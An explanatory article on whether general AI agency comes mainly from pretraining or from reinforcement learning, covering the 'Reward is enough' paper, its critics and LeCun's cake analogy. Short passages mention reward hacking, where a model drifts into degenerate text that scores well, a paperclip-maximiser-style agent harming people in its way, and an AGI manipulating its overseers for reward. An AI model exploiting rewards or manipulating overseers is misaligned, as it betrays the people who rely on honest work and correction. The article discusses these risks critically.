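# "Reward is enough" and the cake analogy: is general agency learned from reward or from pretraining?

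## Pretraining, reinforcement learning and what an agent is

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Claude are neural networks, which are large mathematical functions with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that developers set by training. Since about 2024, developers have built the leading systems in two main steps. In pretraining, the network learns to predict the next piece of a very large body of existing data, mostly text. In reinforcement learning (RL), it learns by trial and error, and behaviour that earned more reward becomes more likely. Researchers disagree about which step is the source of general agency, roughly the ability to pursue many kinds of goal in many kinds of setting. In 2016 Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook, attributed intelligence mainly to prediction, comparing it to a cake on which RL is only the cherry. "Reward is enough", a 2021 paper by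 four researchers at the AI company DeepMind, attributes it mainly to reward.

### Learning by prediction

A language model assigns probabilities to text. It works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and for any run of tokens it gives a probability to each token that could come next. Lambert (2026), in *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, uses the opening "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Suppose that the next token in the training text is "George". If the network gave "George" a probability of 0.5, its loss (the measure of error that training reduces) is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If it gave only 0.01, the loss is about 4.6. For the token x at position t the rule is:

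loss = −log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that came next. It is near zero when that probability is close to one, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Training repeatedly adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. Lambert, who helped build the open Olmo models, puts the usual amount of training text at 5 to 50 trillion tokens or more, which laboratories select from 10 to 20 times as much.

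Nobody has to label this data, because the text supplies the right answer at every position. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining as behaviour cloning, or copying recorded behaviour, because the network imitates whoever wrote the text. The loss counts every token equally, so a misplaced comma can add as much to it as a wrong result in a calculation.

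Pretraining produces a base model, a language model that has had no further training. It continues the text it is given. When Lambert gave the opening above to the base version of Meta's Llama 3.1, it named George W. Bush and then went on to the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona. The output contained the information, but the model kept producing text of the same kind where a person would have stopped.

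Developers now often add midtraining, a late stage of pretraining on selected data such as mathematics, code and worked reasoning. The term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024 (*OctoThinker*, 2025). It has no standard definition, so *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) provisionally defines it as a phase that is shorter than pretraining, longer than fine-tuning, and uses more specialised data mixed with some general data. The experiments in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) keep the pretraining objective during this phase and only narrow the data. Midtraining therefore counts as learning from prediction rather than from reward. But developers partly choose its data to prepare the model for RL, which makes it harder to tell what RL itself contributed. A model that reasons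 well after RL may have learned some of that from the worked solutions it saw in midtraining.

Supervised fine-tuning uses the same loss to train the model to copy example answers. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 such examples for InstructGPT in 2022, by Lambert's count, and the open Tülu 3 project used about a million in 2024. After this stage, the model answers a question instead of continuing it.

### Learning from reward

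In reinforcement learning (RL), the learner repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward, which is a number that scores the result. Its policy, here the network, gives the probability of each action in each situation. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward, without showing the learner the right action.

Lambert, in *Lecture 3*, of his online course, maps this loop onto a language model. The situation is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action is the next token, and the reward usually arrives once, when the answer is complete. The basic way to learn from it is the policy-gradient update, in a form that goes back to an algorithm of 1992 by the name of REINFORCE:

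Δθ = α (R − b) ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ is the parameters and Δθ is the change to them. The policy π gave action a probability π(a | s) in situation s, and R is the reward that followed. The term ∇ log π(a | s) is the direction to move the parameters to make the action more likely. The baseline b is typically the average reward in that situation, and α sets the size of the step. The update makes an action more likely if its reward was above the baseline and less likely if it was below, and a larger difference produces a larger change. Subtracting b removes much of the noise in the update without changing its average direction.

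For example, suppose a policy is asked for the sum of all prime numbers below 20, which is 77. The policy has a single parameter θ and gives the right answer with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ). At the start θ is −1.39, so p is 20%. A right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, so the average reward is 0.2, which serves as the baseline b. If the policy answers 77, the reward exceeds the baseline by 0.8. The gradient of log p is 1 − p, also 0.8, so with α = 1 the update is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. This raises θ to −0.75 and p to about 32%. A wrong answer would raise θ by only 0.04 and p to just under 21%.

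If a policy instead finds the right answer once in 10,000 attempts, nearly every attempt fails, and each failure moves θ by about one hundred-millionth. A policy that always fails or always succeeds learns nothing, because every reward equals the baseline. *Reasoning Training & Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of Lambert's online textbook *RLHF Book*, reports that many developers first filter their problems, keeping only those that the starting model solves 20 to 80% of the time. RL of this kind needs some early successes to learn from, and in a language model the first ones come from pretraining. That dependence is a large part of the case for crediting prediction with general agency, but it leaves open how much a policy can improve once it begins to succeed.

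The formula also shows how close RL is to supervised fine-tuning. Replacing (R − b) with 1 and letting a be an answer that a person wrote gives the fine-tuning update. Fine-tuning trains the model to reproduce other people's answers, whereas in RL the model produces its own and the score determines which of them to strengthen. The drawback of RL is that the score gives the model little information to learn from. A page of reasoning may receive a single number, and in the simplest form of the method every token shares it, including those in false starts.

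### Who or what gives the reward

For many tasks, such as Lambert's example of explaining the moon landing to a six-year-old, people can recognise a good answer but cannot write a formula for one. RL from human feedback therefore learns the reward from people's judgements. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to give the preferred answer the higher score. The gap between the two scores determines the reward model's predicted probability that a person would prefer the first answer. RL then trains the language model to produce answers with higher scores, minus a penalty for drifting far from the model that RL started with. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so without the penalty the language model can drift into repetitive or degenerate text that happens to score well.

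Reasoning RL needs no such approximation, because it trains a language model on tasks whose outcome can be checked automatically, such as mathematics and code. The technical literature mostly calls it "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards". In Lambert's examples in *Lecture 5*, a program compares the final answer with 77, or runs the model's code and tests whether it gives 55 as the tenth Fibonacci number. The reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The RLHF Book describes a cycle of sampling several answers to each of many questions, adjusting the parameters towards the correct ones, and returning to the same questions. This training may go through a small set of questions hundreds or thousands of times, whereas supervised fine-tuning usually goes through its examples once or twice. Many developers drop the drift penalty, since an exact checker leaves the model less to exploit.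 However, the checker tests only the outcome, so a faulty derivation that reaches 77 gets the same reward as a sound one.

### What an agent is

*The AI Agent Index* (2025), a catalogue of AI agents, acknowledges that computer scientists have no agreed definition of an agent. The loosest definition, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors, including a thermostat. Later definitions are narrower. The Index's criteria are that a system can reach a goal without precise instructions, affect the world with little human mediation, and act as if pursuing an objective. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) adds that an agent persists over time and that its environment is not fully specified in advance.

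Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, compare seven definitions and draw four dimensions from them: autonomy (acting without outside direction), efficacy (causal effect on the environment), goal complexity and generality. None of these requires a system to have beliefs or desires like a person's. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel then rate four systems on scales from 0 to 5.

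| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, a Go-playing program | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

The numbers are informed judgements and are not suited to arithmetic, but they show that a system can be high in agency and low in breadth, or the reverse. AlphaGo pursues one goal through a long series of moves and can do nothing else. ChatGPT-3.5 handles requests in many fields, but it responds only when prompted and cannot act online. General agency requires both agency and breadth, because it is the ability to pursue many different goals over many steps in varied environments, adjusting actions to results.

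Agency differs from both knowledge and skill at answering single questions. A base model may hold a good deal of information about railways, fares and refund rules without ever booking a journey. A reasoning model might work out the cheapest route from a timetable in its prompt, and its task ends there. An agent asked to book the trip may have to open the booking site, find that the train is full, choose a later one, notice that the payment failed and try again without buying two tickets. It finds out most of what it needs to know along the way, from the results of its own actions.

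Zhang and colleagues express this difference formally. In the usual RL of language models, an episode has one step, in which the model receives a prompt, writes an answer and gets a score. In what they call agentic RL, an episode has many steps, the model sees only part of the state of the world, and it can make tool calls as well as write text. It is trained to maximize the sum of rewards over the whole episode, with later rewards counting for less. The boundary is less sharp than these definitions suggest, because a long written solution can contain plans, checks and corrections, which an agent also needs. But writing a solution changes only the text, and the model gets no response from its surroundings as it writes, so a high score in a mathematics competition is weak evidence of agency.

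Zhang and colleagues also define agentic RL as training in which RL gives the model planning, tool use and other agentic abilities. This definition assumes the point in dispute, so it can't count as evidence for it. Agency may also have sources other than pretraining and RL. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that the same underlying model can have a very different profile depending on the tools and software around it. Unless the tools are held fixed, comparing a chatbot with a later agent therefore mixes the effects of at least three changes, in pretraining, RL and tools.

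AIXI, which Marcus Hutter set out in a 2005 book, is a theoretical ideal of a fully general agent. It combines Solomonoff induction, a universal method of prediction, with a rule for choosing actions by their expected reward. No computer can run it, but it suggests that prediction and reward may play different roles in one agent, and that the practical dispute is over how much of the agent's learning must come from each.

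### From game players to tool-using agents

- 2013–2019: RL agents mastered games, from Atari video games to Go and StarCraft II. AlphaGo, the best known, learned from records of professional games as well as from playing against itself.

- 2020: OpenAI presented GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters that learned by prediction alone. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed that it could take on new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, with no change to its parameters. On the quiz benchmark TriviaQA such examples raised its accuracy from 64.3% to 71.2%. They also expected pure prediction to hit limits, suggested that useful systems might be better thought of as "taking goal-directed actions", and named RL among the promising additions.

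- 2022: OpenAI's InstructGPT and ChatGPT brought human-feedback training into wide use. Researchers had tried the method on Atari games in 2017 and on language models in 2019.

- September 2024: OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent product of reasoning RL. The RLHF Book notes that this training seems to have become workable only with leading models from about 2024 onwards, and infers that it needed a certain level of underlying ability. Better tools and more stable training arrived in the same period, so the timing alone does not prove the inference.

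- January 2025: The Chinese company DeepSeek published R1, together with R1-Zero, a variant that went straight from base model to RL. By December Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, was describing checker-scored RL as the major new stage of training, in a passage that Willison (2025) reproduced.

- 2025–2026: Developers extended RL from single answers to tasks with tools. In this setting, as *SENTINEL* (2026) describes it, a model issues tool calls in a working software environment, observes what comes back, and earns reward for the finished task or for steps along the way. OpenAI's o3 combined reasoning with tool use in 2025, and DeepSeek V3.2 built its reasoning into tool use that December. Lambert describes the open models of early 2026, among them Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, as a move from reasoning models towards agents that work through long tasks.

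## What "Reward is enough" claims

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) offers a single explanation for all the abilities people associate with intelligence. David Silver had led the work on AlphaGo, and his co-authors were Richard Sutton, who had co-written the standard textbook on RL, and Satinder Singh and Doina Precup, both established RL researchers. The paper came out in May 2021, about a year after GPT-3, and consists of arguments and examples, with no new experiments.

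Researchers had usually given each ability a separate goal. They treated perception as labelling objects correctly, language as a collection of tasks such as parsing sentences and detecting sentiment, and social intelligence as the search for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Silver and colleagues proposed that one goal, maximising reward, could account for all of these abilities and also explain why they exist. Defining perception as correct labelling describes what an animal does when it tells a crocodile from a log, but not why it needs that ability, which is to avoid being eaten.

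### Three separate claims

Sutton's reward hypothesis, which is older than "Reward is enough", is that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" amounts to maximising the expected total of a single number that the agent receives over time (quoted in Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022, *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*). This is a claim about what rewards can express, and it implies nothing about which abilities an agent will have or how it will get them.

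The reward-is-enough hypothesis holds that intelligence and all its abilities "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward". On this view, abilities such as perception and language help the agent get more reward from its environment. A footnote distinguishes this from the reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal has a matching reward. One could accept the reward hypothesis and still doubt that maximising any one reward would produce perception, language and planning.

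Silver and colleagues hypothesise that object recognition will appear even when an agent is rewarded for something else, such as getting food, because the agent needs to recognise objects to get the food. This goes beyond the trivial claim that a designer can produce almost any behaviour by rewarding it directly, for example by rewarding a system each time it identifies an object correctly.

The hypothesis applies to any agent that is good at maximising reward, whether it became so through evolution, hand-written rules or learning. The RL-agent conjecture is that, in a complex enough environment, a powerful agent that learns by trial and error will in practice develop advanced forms of intelligence. Silver and colleagues write that, if correct, the conjecture offers a complete path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), an artificial system that can flexibly achieve a variety of goals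 in different contexts.

Sutton made the same distinction in AIhub's 2021 interview *What is AI?*. The psychologist Stephen Hanson asked him why the paper did not discuss how an agent builds internal models of the world. Sutton answered that it could not, because the paper was about the problem and not the methods for solving it: "Reward is enough for the problem, in my eyes, not for the solution." Someone could therefore accept the hypothesis and reject the conjecture, for instance if they think that human abilities all serve some reward but that trial and error is far too slow a way to build them into a machine.

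### The argument, premise by premise

The paper starts from the usual RL loop of observation, action and reward, in a very general form. The agent can base each action on everything it has observed and done. It has limited memory and must choose in real time, so a squirrel that hasn't yet decided whether to run from a hawk has in effect chosen to stay put. The environment is everything outside the decision-maker, including the agent's body.

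Silver and colleagues' first premise is the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. They add that rewards can represent a wide variety of goals.

"Reward is enough" next claims that an agent needs many abilities to earn reward in a rich environment. A squirrel that acts to minimise its hunger must tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them on branches and in leaves, choose where to bury them, remember the places, and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. Earning that one reward takes perception, motor control, planning, memory and some social intelligence. Similarly, Silver and colleagues argue that a kitchen robot rewarded for cleanliness would benefit from understanding conversation, because it could then predict where the next mess will be.

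From this, "Reward is enough" infers that whatever maximises reward in such an environment must have the abilities that the environment demands. This inference depends heavily on the word "maximises". Squirrels live in the same natural world as humans and survive without maximising their supply of nuts. They have never built a machine to harvest nuts, although it would bring in far more of them. So a rich environment guarantees a wide range of abilities only in an agent that gets close to the highest reward possible with its body and brain, and the paper gives no way to tell how close the agent must get.

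The last premise is that almost any reward will do. Silver and colleagues imagine an agent that receives +1 each time it collects a round pebble. To collect as many as possible, it may need to classify pebbles, travel to beaches, understand how tides move pebbles, persuade people to help, quarry and shape new pebbles, or set up a pebble-collecting corporation. They conclude that the path to general intelligence may be quite robust to the choice of reward, since many different rewards would require similar abilities. This example has the same limitation as the squirrel example. An agent can also earn a steady reward by picking up pebbles along one beach, and it would need the more advanced abilities only if it kept looking for ways to collect more.

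"Reward is enough" argues that general intelligence follows from a single long stream of experience. An animal's life is varied enough that it must achieve many subgoals, such as foraging, fighting and fleeing, to satisfy its hunger or reproduce. An artificial agent with a sufficiently rich stream of experience might likewise need general intelligence just to keep its battery charged. The argument depends heavily on the environment, and a set of McGill University lecture slides on the paper, also titled *Reward is Enough*, suggests that "Interaction + Goals are enough" might be a better title.

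The conjecture needs a further argument, because knowing that a problem requires intelligence doesn't tell us how an agent could solve it. Silver and colleagues argue that learning from experience is the most natural and general way to maximise reward, and that no designer could program in advance for everything a long-lived agent will meet. They reason that if an agent can continually adjust its behaviour to increase its reward, it must eventually acquire any ability that its environment repeatedly requires. This argument depends heavily on the agent continuing to improve, and one that almost never succeeds can stay stuck for longer than anyone is willing to run it. As evidence that agents do keep learning in practice, they cite AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, which learned Go, chess and shogi by playing against itself, and agents that learned Atari games and robotic grasping. They acknowledge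 that these environments are far narrower than the natural world.

### Prediction, imitation and fixed data

Silver and colleagues also consider whether other objectives could be enough for intelligence. They write that prediction may help an agent understand its experience but gives no principle for selecting actions, and so "cannot in isolation be enough for goal-oriented intelligence". For instance, a perfect weather forecast isn't enough to decide whether to take an umbrella, because the decision also depends on how much one minds getting wet.

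This argument is weaker against language models than against weather forecasts. A language model predicts what people write, and writing is an action, so the model can act by producing the text it predicts. Silver and colleagues have a separate argument about learning to act by imitation. They grant that, given enough human data, one might imagine all the abilities of human intelligence emerging from supervised learning. But they argue that supervised learning could not produce an intelligence able to pursue non-human goals in non-human environments, and that it may be limited to behaviour people already exhibit, with no way to discover creative new solutions.

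"Reward is enough" also argues that offline learning, in which an agent learns from a fixed data set without acting, may be enough only for problems that the data already largely solves. For example, a large record of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to contain the behaviour needed to build a nut harvester. An agent can generalise beyond its data, but in a complex environment it will do so imperfectly, and the data it most needs may have almost no chance of being in the record. An agent that acts can test its knowledge where it is weakest and find behaviour that gets more reward than anything in the data.

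Silver and colleagues credit language modelling with success in grammar, meaning, summarisation and dialogue, citing the GPT-3 paper among other examples. But they suggest that on its own it may not produce full language ability, for four reasons. People combine language with sight, gesture and action, as when two of them carry an awkward object through a door. They use it to achieve things, as when a salesperson adjusts a pitch to make more sales. What is useful to say depends on the speaker's situation, so a miner needs to talk about the stability of rocks and a farmer about the fertility of soil. And new events, such as an unfamiliar disease, may call for uses of language that no existing collection of text contains.

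Broader data could remove some of these limits without any reward, since a network can learn to predict images and gestures as well as words. The salesperson is a harder case, because a model trained on sales conversations learns how both good and bad salespeople talk, and the prediction loss doesn't favour the pitches that worked. Prompting the model for a successful pitch may partly make up for this, but only to the extent that the data shows which pitches succeeded.

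Silver and colleagues count evolution, another rival explanation of intelligence, as a case of reward maximisation, with reproductive success as the reward. They object to the theory that brains work by minimising surprise, saying it provides no way to direct an intelligence towards many different goals.

### What the paper concedes

Silver and colleagues do not guarantee sample efficiency, meaning that an agent can learn from little experience. They write that how fast and how far abilities emerge will depend on the environment, the learning algorithm and its built-in assumptions, and that one can construct artificial environments in which learning fails. The conjecture is therefore a claim about what will happen in practice, not a theorem, and it requires that agents become intelligent in a practical amount of time.

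"Reward is enough" also allows for innate knowledge. A newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. Evolution supplies this knowledge in animals, and designers can supply it in machines. Silver and colleagues expect innate knowledge to matter less as environments become richer and lives longer, because no agent can hold everything that every possible life might require. For example, someone born in the Arctic needs to know about polar bears and glaciers, while someone born in Africa needs to know about lions and savannah.

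"Reward is enough" makes its largest concession in reply to the worry that a single number contains too little information to learn from. It answers that an effective agent may use additional signals from its experience. The agent can learn to predict its own future reward, which gives it feedback long before the reward itself arrives. It can learn to predict its observations and plan with those predictions. It can also learn by watching other agents, such as a parent or a rival, without trying everything itself.

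These concessions make the hypothesis compatible with a network that learns to predict text and then uses what it learned to earn reward, since the pretraining can count as either built-in knowledge or an additional signal. Such a network gives the conjecture much less support, because trial and error would have started from abilities that pretraining had produced. Silver and Sutton moved towards a stricter position in 2025 and 2026, arguing for learning from experience over learning from human data.

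### Is the hypothesis too vague to fail?

Herbert Roitblat, a cognitive scientist, made this objection in TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021), within weeks of the paper's publication. He considers the argument circular because Silver and colleagues define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure that success by reward, and then present maximising reward as the explanation of intelligence. Roitblat compares this to Molière's doctor, who says opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

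He also objects that the hypothesis treats every ability as the solution to some problem. An ability might instead be a side effect of something else, like the decorated spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, an example he takes from the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin. Spandrels are the roughly triangular spaces between neighbouring arches. They look as if the architect designed the building around them, but they are a by-product of choosing arches. Even if an ability arose as a side effect, one can nearly always invent a reward afterwards that it might have served.

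Sutton partly accepted the charge of circularity, saying in the AIhub interview that anyone with a general computational ability to maximise reward is intelligent "almost by definition". Bowling and colleagues make the same connection more formally, reasoning that if intelligence is the ability to achieve goals, and every goal is a reward, then solving RL is sufficient for building AI. The link between simple rewards and particular abilities can still be tested. Agents that earned nearly all the available reward in a rich environment without, say, language or planning would be evidence against the hypothesis. But Roitblat's criticism is largely right here, because "Reward is enough" does not define how rich an environment must be and refers to "most if not all" abilities, so a defender could explain away nearly any such result.

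His objection applies less to the conjecture, because people can build learning agents and see what they do. It still applies in part, because when an agent fails to become intelligent, a defender can always reply that the agent was not powerful enough or the environment was not rich enough.

### Can one number express every goal?

Two groups of critics questioned the use of a single number as the reward. The first group came from inside the field and included Singh and Precup. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that some tasks have no matching Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the current state and action.

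In their clearest example, an agent moves between two states and can take action a or b in each. The task is to use each action in exactly one state, so there are two acceptable policies. If a Markov reward made both of them optimal, a and b would each be an optimal choice in either state. But an agent that makes an optimal choice in every state is behaving optimally overall, so using the same action in both states would be optimal too. No Markov reward can therefore make both acceptable policies optimal without also making the unacceptable ones optimal. The same problem arises for an agent on a grid whose task is to keep moving in any one direction, when the state records only its position.

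Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every setting, they found some sets that no Markov reward could express. The share of sets that a Markov reward could express fell as the policies in a set became less alike.

The usual reply is to enlarge the state. If it also recorded the agent's last move, a reward could simply pay for repeating that move. Bowling and colleagues, whose authors include Abel, later worked out exactly what a goal must be like for a Markov reward to exist. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over possible histories, including gambles between histories, and prove that a matching reward exists if and only if the preferences meet five conditions:

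- Completeness: the preferences rank every pair of options, though they may rank two as equal.
- Transitivity: they contain no cycles.
- Independence: the preference between two options stays the same when each is mixed, at the same odds, with the same third option.
- Continuity: when one option is better than a second and the second better than a third, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the one in the middle.
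- Temporal γ-indifference: adding the same first step to two futures changes the difference in value between them by a factor that depends only on that step.

The first four are the standard conditions of expected-utility theory, and the fifth is new. When all five hold, the value u of a history that begins with step t and continues with h is:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

Here r(t) is the reward for the step and γ(t), between 0 and 1, is the weight on everything after it. The two-state task violates the fifth condition. The theorem implies that the reward hypothesis is true of only some goals, and anyone who rejects it has to defend a goal that violates one of the conditions. This is sometimes reasonable, as when a person finds justice and mercy impossible to compare, which violates completeness.

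None of this directly counts against the reward-is-enough hypothesis. The hypothesis requires only that pursuing some simple reward should produce many abilities, and a squirrel's hunger provides such a reward even if no reward can express some other goals. Abel and colleagues left the newer hypothesis to future work. They also set aside how reward affects learning, so their theorem does not apply to the conjecture either.

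In *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021), Vamplew, Smith and colleagues dispute the hypothesis itself, arguing that intelligence involves balancing conflicting objectives, such as food, safety and social standing, and that a scalar (a single number) cannot represent this adequately. Silver and colleagues had written that a scalar reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues answer that weighting rules out some solutions. Suppose a delivery robot has three routes. The motorway scores 10 for speed and 0 for safety, the footpath scores 0 and 10, and the back road scores 4 on both. With weight w on speed and 1 − w on safety, the reward is 10w for the motorway, 10(1 − w) for the footpath and 4 for the back road. Whatever w is, the reward for either the motorway or the footpath is at least 5, so the robot never takes the back road, even if its owner would prefer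 a balance.

But a reward need not be a weighted sum. If the robot's reward were the lower of its two scores, which is still a single number, the robot would take the back road. A stronger example is an owner for whom any gain in safety, however small, outweighs any gain in speed. When safety and speed both vary continuously, no single number can represent this ranking. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) shows that rewards with several components can pick out any given set of deterministic policies, including those in Abel and colleagues' examples. Bowling and colleagues reply that gaining this extra power means breaking at least one of their conditions, and the safety-first owner's ranking does break continuity. The example therefore counts against single-number rewards only if rational goals can break that condition.

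Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Animals have separate systems for hunger, thirst, pain and social contact, which work on different timescales because pain needs an immediate response and hunger can wait. Some brain regions seem to put these needs on a common scale, but they give food more weight when the animal is hungry, so the relative weights keep changing. A defender can answer that "Reward is enough" counts the body as part of the environment, so a single reward can depend on how hungry the body is. Sutton answered in the interview that people trade off a nice car against a nice house all the time, and that such goals are strategies for getting one ultimate reward. He called the single number his null hypothesis and admitted that he took many years to become comfortable with it.

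The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Vamplew and colleagues accept that a scalar reward is enough for knowledge, learning, imitation and basic language. They also concede that an agent with one reward could conceivably develop several internal ones, much as selection for reproduction produced animals with separate drives. But they think it is more practical to design those objectives in from the start.

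### Objections to building AGI this way

One of their arguments does bear on the conjecture. They point out that an agent that has only ever seen one reward has no basis for adapting when the reward changes, whereas an agent that tracks several objectives can learn about all of them and switch almost at once. Silver and colleagues would answer that in a rich environment new tasks appear as subgoals of the same reward, so the agent becomes flexible without the reward changing. That answer is good for an animal but less good for general agency, which includes pursuing many different goals. A highly capable pebble collector could work out how to gather shells, but it would do so on request only if this brought in more pebbles. To make it useful to other people, a designer would have to include their requests in the reward.

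Vamplew and colleagues also object on safety grounds that the pebble collector is strikingly similar to the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine enslaves humanity and uses up all available resources to make paperclips. Silver and colleagues present their example as good news and do not discuss what their agent might do to people who get in its way. This objection is an argument against carrying out the programme, but it is not evidence that the programme would fail, since the danger arises only if the conjecture is at least partly true.

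In the post *Reward Is Not Enough* (2021), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues against the idea that one reward could train a whole mind. He asks the reader to design the brain of a young songbird. The obvious reward for singing is higher when the song sounds better. But the bird must also decide how much time to spend practising, and it needs more practice when it sings badly. One signal can't serve both purposes. According to Byrnes, the brain evolved to send different signals to different parts, so that the part controlling the song is rewarded for good singing, while the part that allocates time gets more reward for practising when the singing is bad.

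Byrnes's second case concerns perception. Suppose a man goes camping, hears a scuttling sound, opens his eyes and sees a huge spider running at him. If the bad experience adjusted his whole brain to make such experiences less likely, he might learn not to go camping, as intended. He might also learn to keep his eyes shut when he hears scuttling, or to stop recognising spiders. To avoid this kind of wishful thinking, the parts of a mind that work out what is true must learn from accuracy, not from how pleasant the answer is. Byrnes notes that low-level sensory processing in the brain seems to learn purely by prediction. He would also want an AGI that designs solar panels to have a separate reward for honesty when it chooses its words, so that it does not learn to manipulate its overseers to get a better panel.

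Byrnes then considers two things Silver and colleagues could mean. If they mean reward in the sense in which evolution rewards reproduction, he says their claim is trivially true, because evolution did produce human intelligence. If they mean that a brain or an AGI learns during its lifetime from a single reward, he thinks the claim is false, because the brain or AGI also needs components that reward does not train directly. He complains that the paper never clearly distinguishes the two meanings. That is slightly unfair, because Silver and colleagues suggest that evolution may explain the brain a baby is born with, and that trial and error may explain how it develops into an adult's, though they let the hypothesis cover both.

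Byrnes anticipates the reply that a system with several components is still RL, only a more sophisticated kind. He says he would accept this, but that he did not get that impression from the paper or its title. The paper supports the reply better than he allows, since it explicitly permits an agent to learn to predict its observations and plan with those predictions. But this makes the conjecture much less distinctive. If any amount of the learning can come from prediction, so long as the whole system serves a reward, then even an agent that learned nearly everything by prediction would count as support for the conjecture.

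Roitblat makes a different objection to the conjecture. He argues that reward selects among the options an agent already has and can't create new ones. A mouse thrown into a cave won't learn to fly and navigate by sonar, however much it would benefit. He applies the point to AlphaZero, whose designers gave it the rules of the game, a representation of the board, a list of possible moves and a method for searching through them, so it never had to discover that it was playing a game. He thinks a general intelligence would have to work out such representations for itself, and that RL can't do this for it.

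Roitblat's objection goes too far as a claim about what is possible. A language model gives some probability to every token, and tokens in the right order can spell out any proof or program, so in that sense all the options already exist. But a correct proof may be thousands of tokens long, and a network that chose tokens at random would in practice never produce one for a reward to strengthen. The objection is therefore about sample efficiency, which Silver and colleagues do not guarantee. A learner needs a source of behaviour that occasionally succeeds, and in 2021 Roitblat could name only genes and programmers as sources.

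## What the cake analogy and other pretraining-first views claim

The pretraining-first view holds that a network can get most of its knowledge and skill from predicting data, and that RL is a small later addition. Pretraining would then give the network a source of early success that Roitblat did not consider. LeCun gave the view its best-known form in 2016 at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Synced's *Yann LeCun Cake Analogy 2.0* (2019) quotes him: "If intelligence is a cake, the bulk of the cake is unsupervised learning". Supervised learning was the icing and RL the cherry. Unsupervised learning means learning from unlabelled data, and LeCun had prediction in mind.

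### The argument from bits

The reasoning behind the cake is a count of how much information each kind of learning gives the machine. LeCun, in *A Path to AI*, a set of slides from about the same time, gives these figures:

| Kind of learning | Part of the cake | What the machine predicts | Information per sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure reinforcement learning | Cherry | One reward, given once in a while | A few bits, for some samples |
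| Supervised learning | Icing | A category or a few numbers | 10 to 10,000 bits |
| Unsupervised or predictive learning | Génoise (the sponge) | Any part of its input from any other part, such as the next frames of a video | Millions of bits |

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Yann LeCun*, LeCun gives the example of sorting a picture into one of 1,000 categories, which takes a little less than 10 bits.

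To explain the cake's proportions, LeCun borrows an argument from Geoffrey Hinton. The brain has about 10¹⁴ connections and a person lives for about 10⁹ seconds, so the brain has about 100,000 connections to set per second. Only the senses deliver information at that rate. LeCun adds that the number of samples a large network needs depends on how much it has to predict for each one. If a network needs a billion bits to set its parameters, it would take a billion RL trials at one bit each, 100 million labeled examples at 10 bits each, or 1,000 video clips at a million bits each. A learner with limited time must therefore get nearly all its knowledge from prediction.

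LeCun's favourite illustration is learning to drive. He told Fridman that most teenagers learn in about 20 hours because they already know how objects move. A driver beside a cliff knows that turning towards it would send the car over. An RL system with no model of the world would have to fall off thousands of times to learn that this is a bad idea, and many more times to learn how to avoid it.

The slides also warn that the millions of bits are "unreliable bits". Only one of a video's many plausible futures actually happens, so much of what the network is trained to predict is accidental. LeCun notes that a network trained simply to minimise its error predicts the average of all the plausible futures, which is a blur. This alone does not change the ranking, because even if only one bit in a thousand were useful, a million-bit clip would still provide more useful information than a single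 reward.

A more serious weakness of counting bits is that some bits matter more than others. In a video of a car driving beside a cliff, most of the bits may describe the texture of the road, while whether the car goes over is a single bit, and the driver needs that one most. Counting bits explains well why RL from scratch is slow, but it is a poor measure of how much each kind of learning contributes to a finished agent.

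LeCun labelled one slide "Not a jab at RL", pointing out that his own laboratory did RL research and had won a 2016 competition for programs that play the video game Doom. He objected to model-free RL, in which the learner finds out which actions earn reward without learning to predict their effects. He thought it worked in games but not really in the real world.

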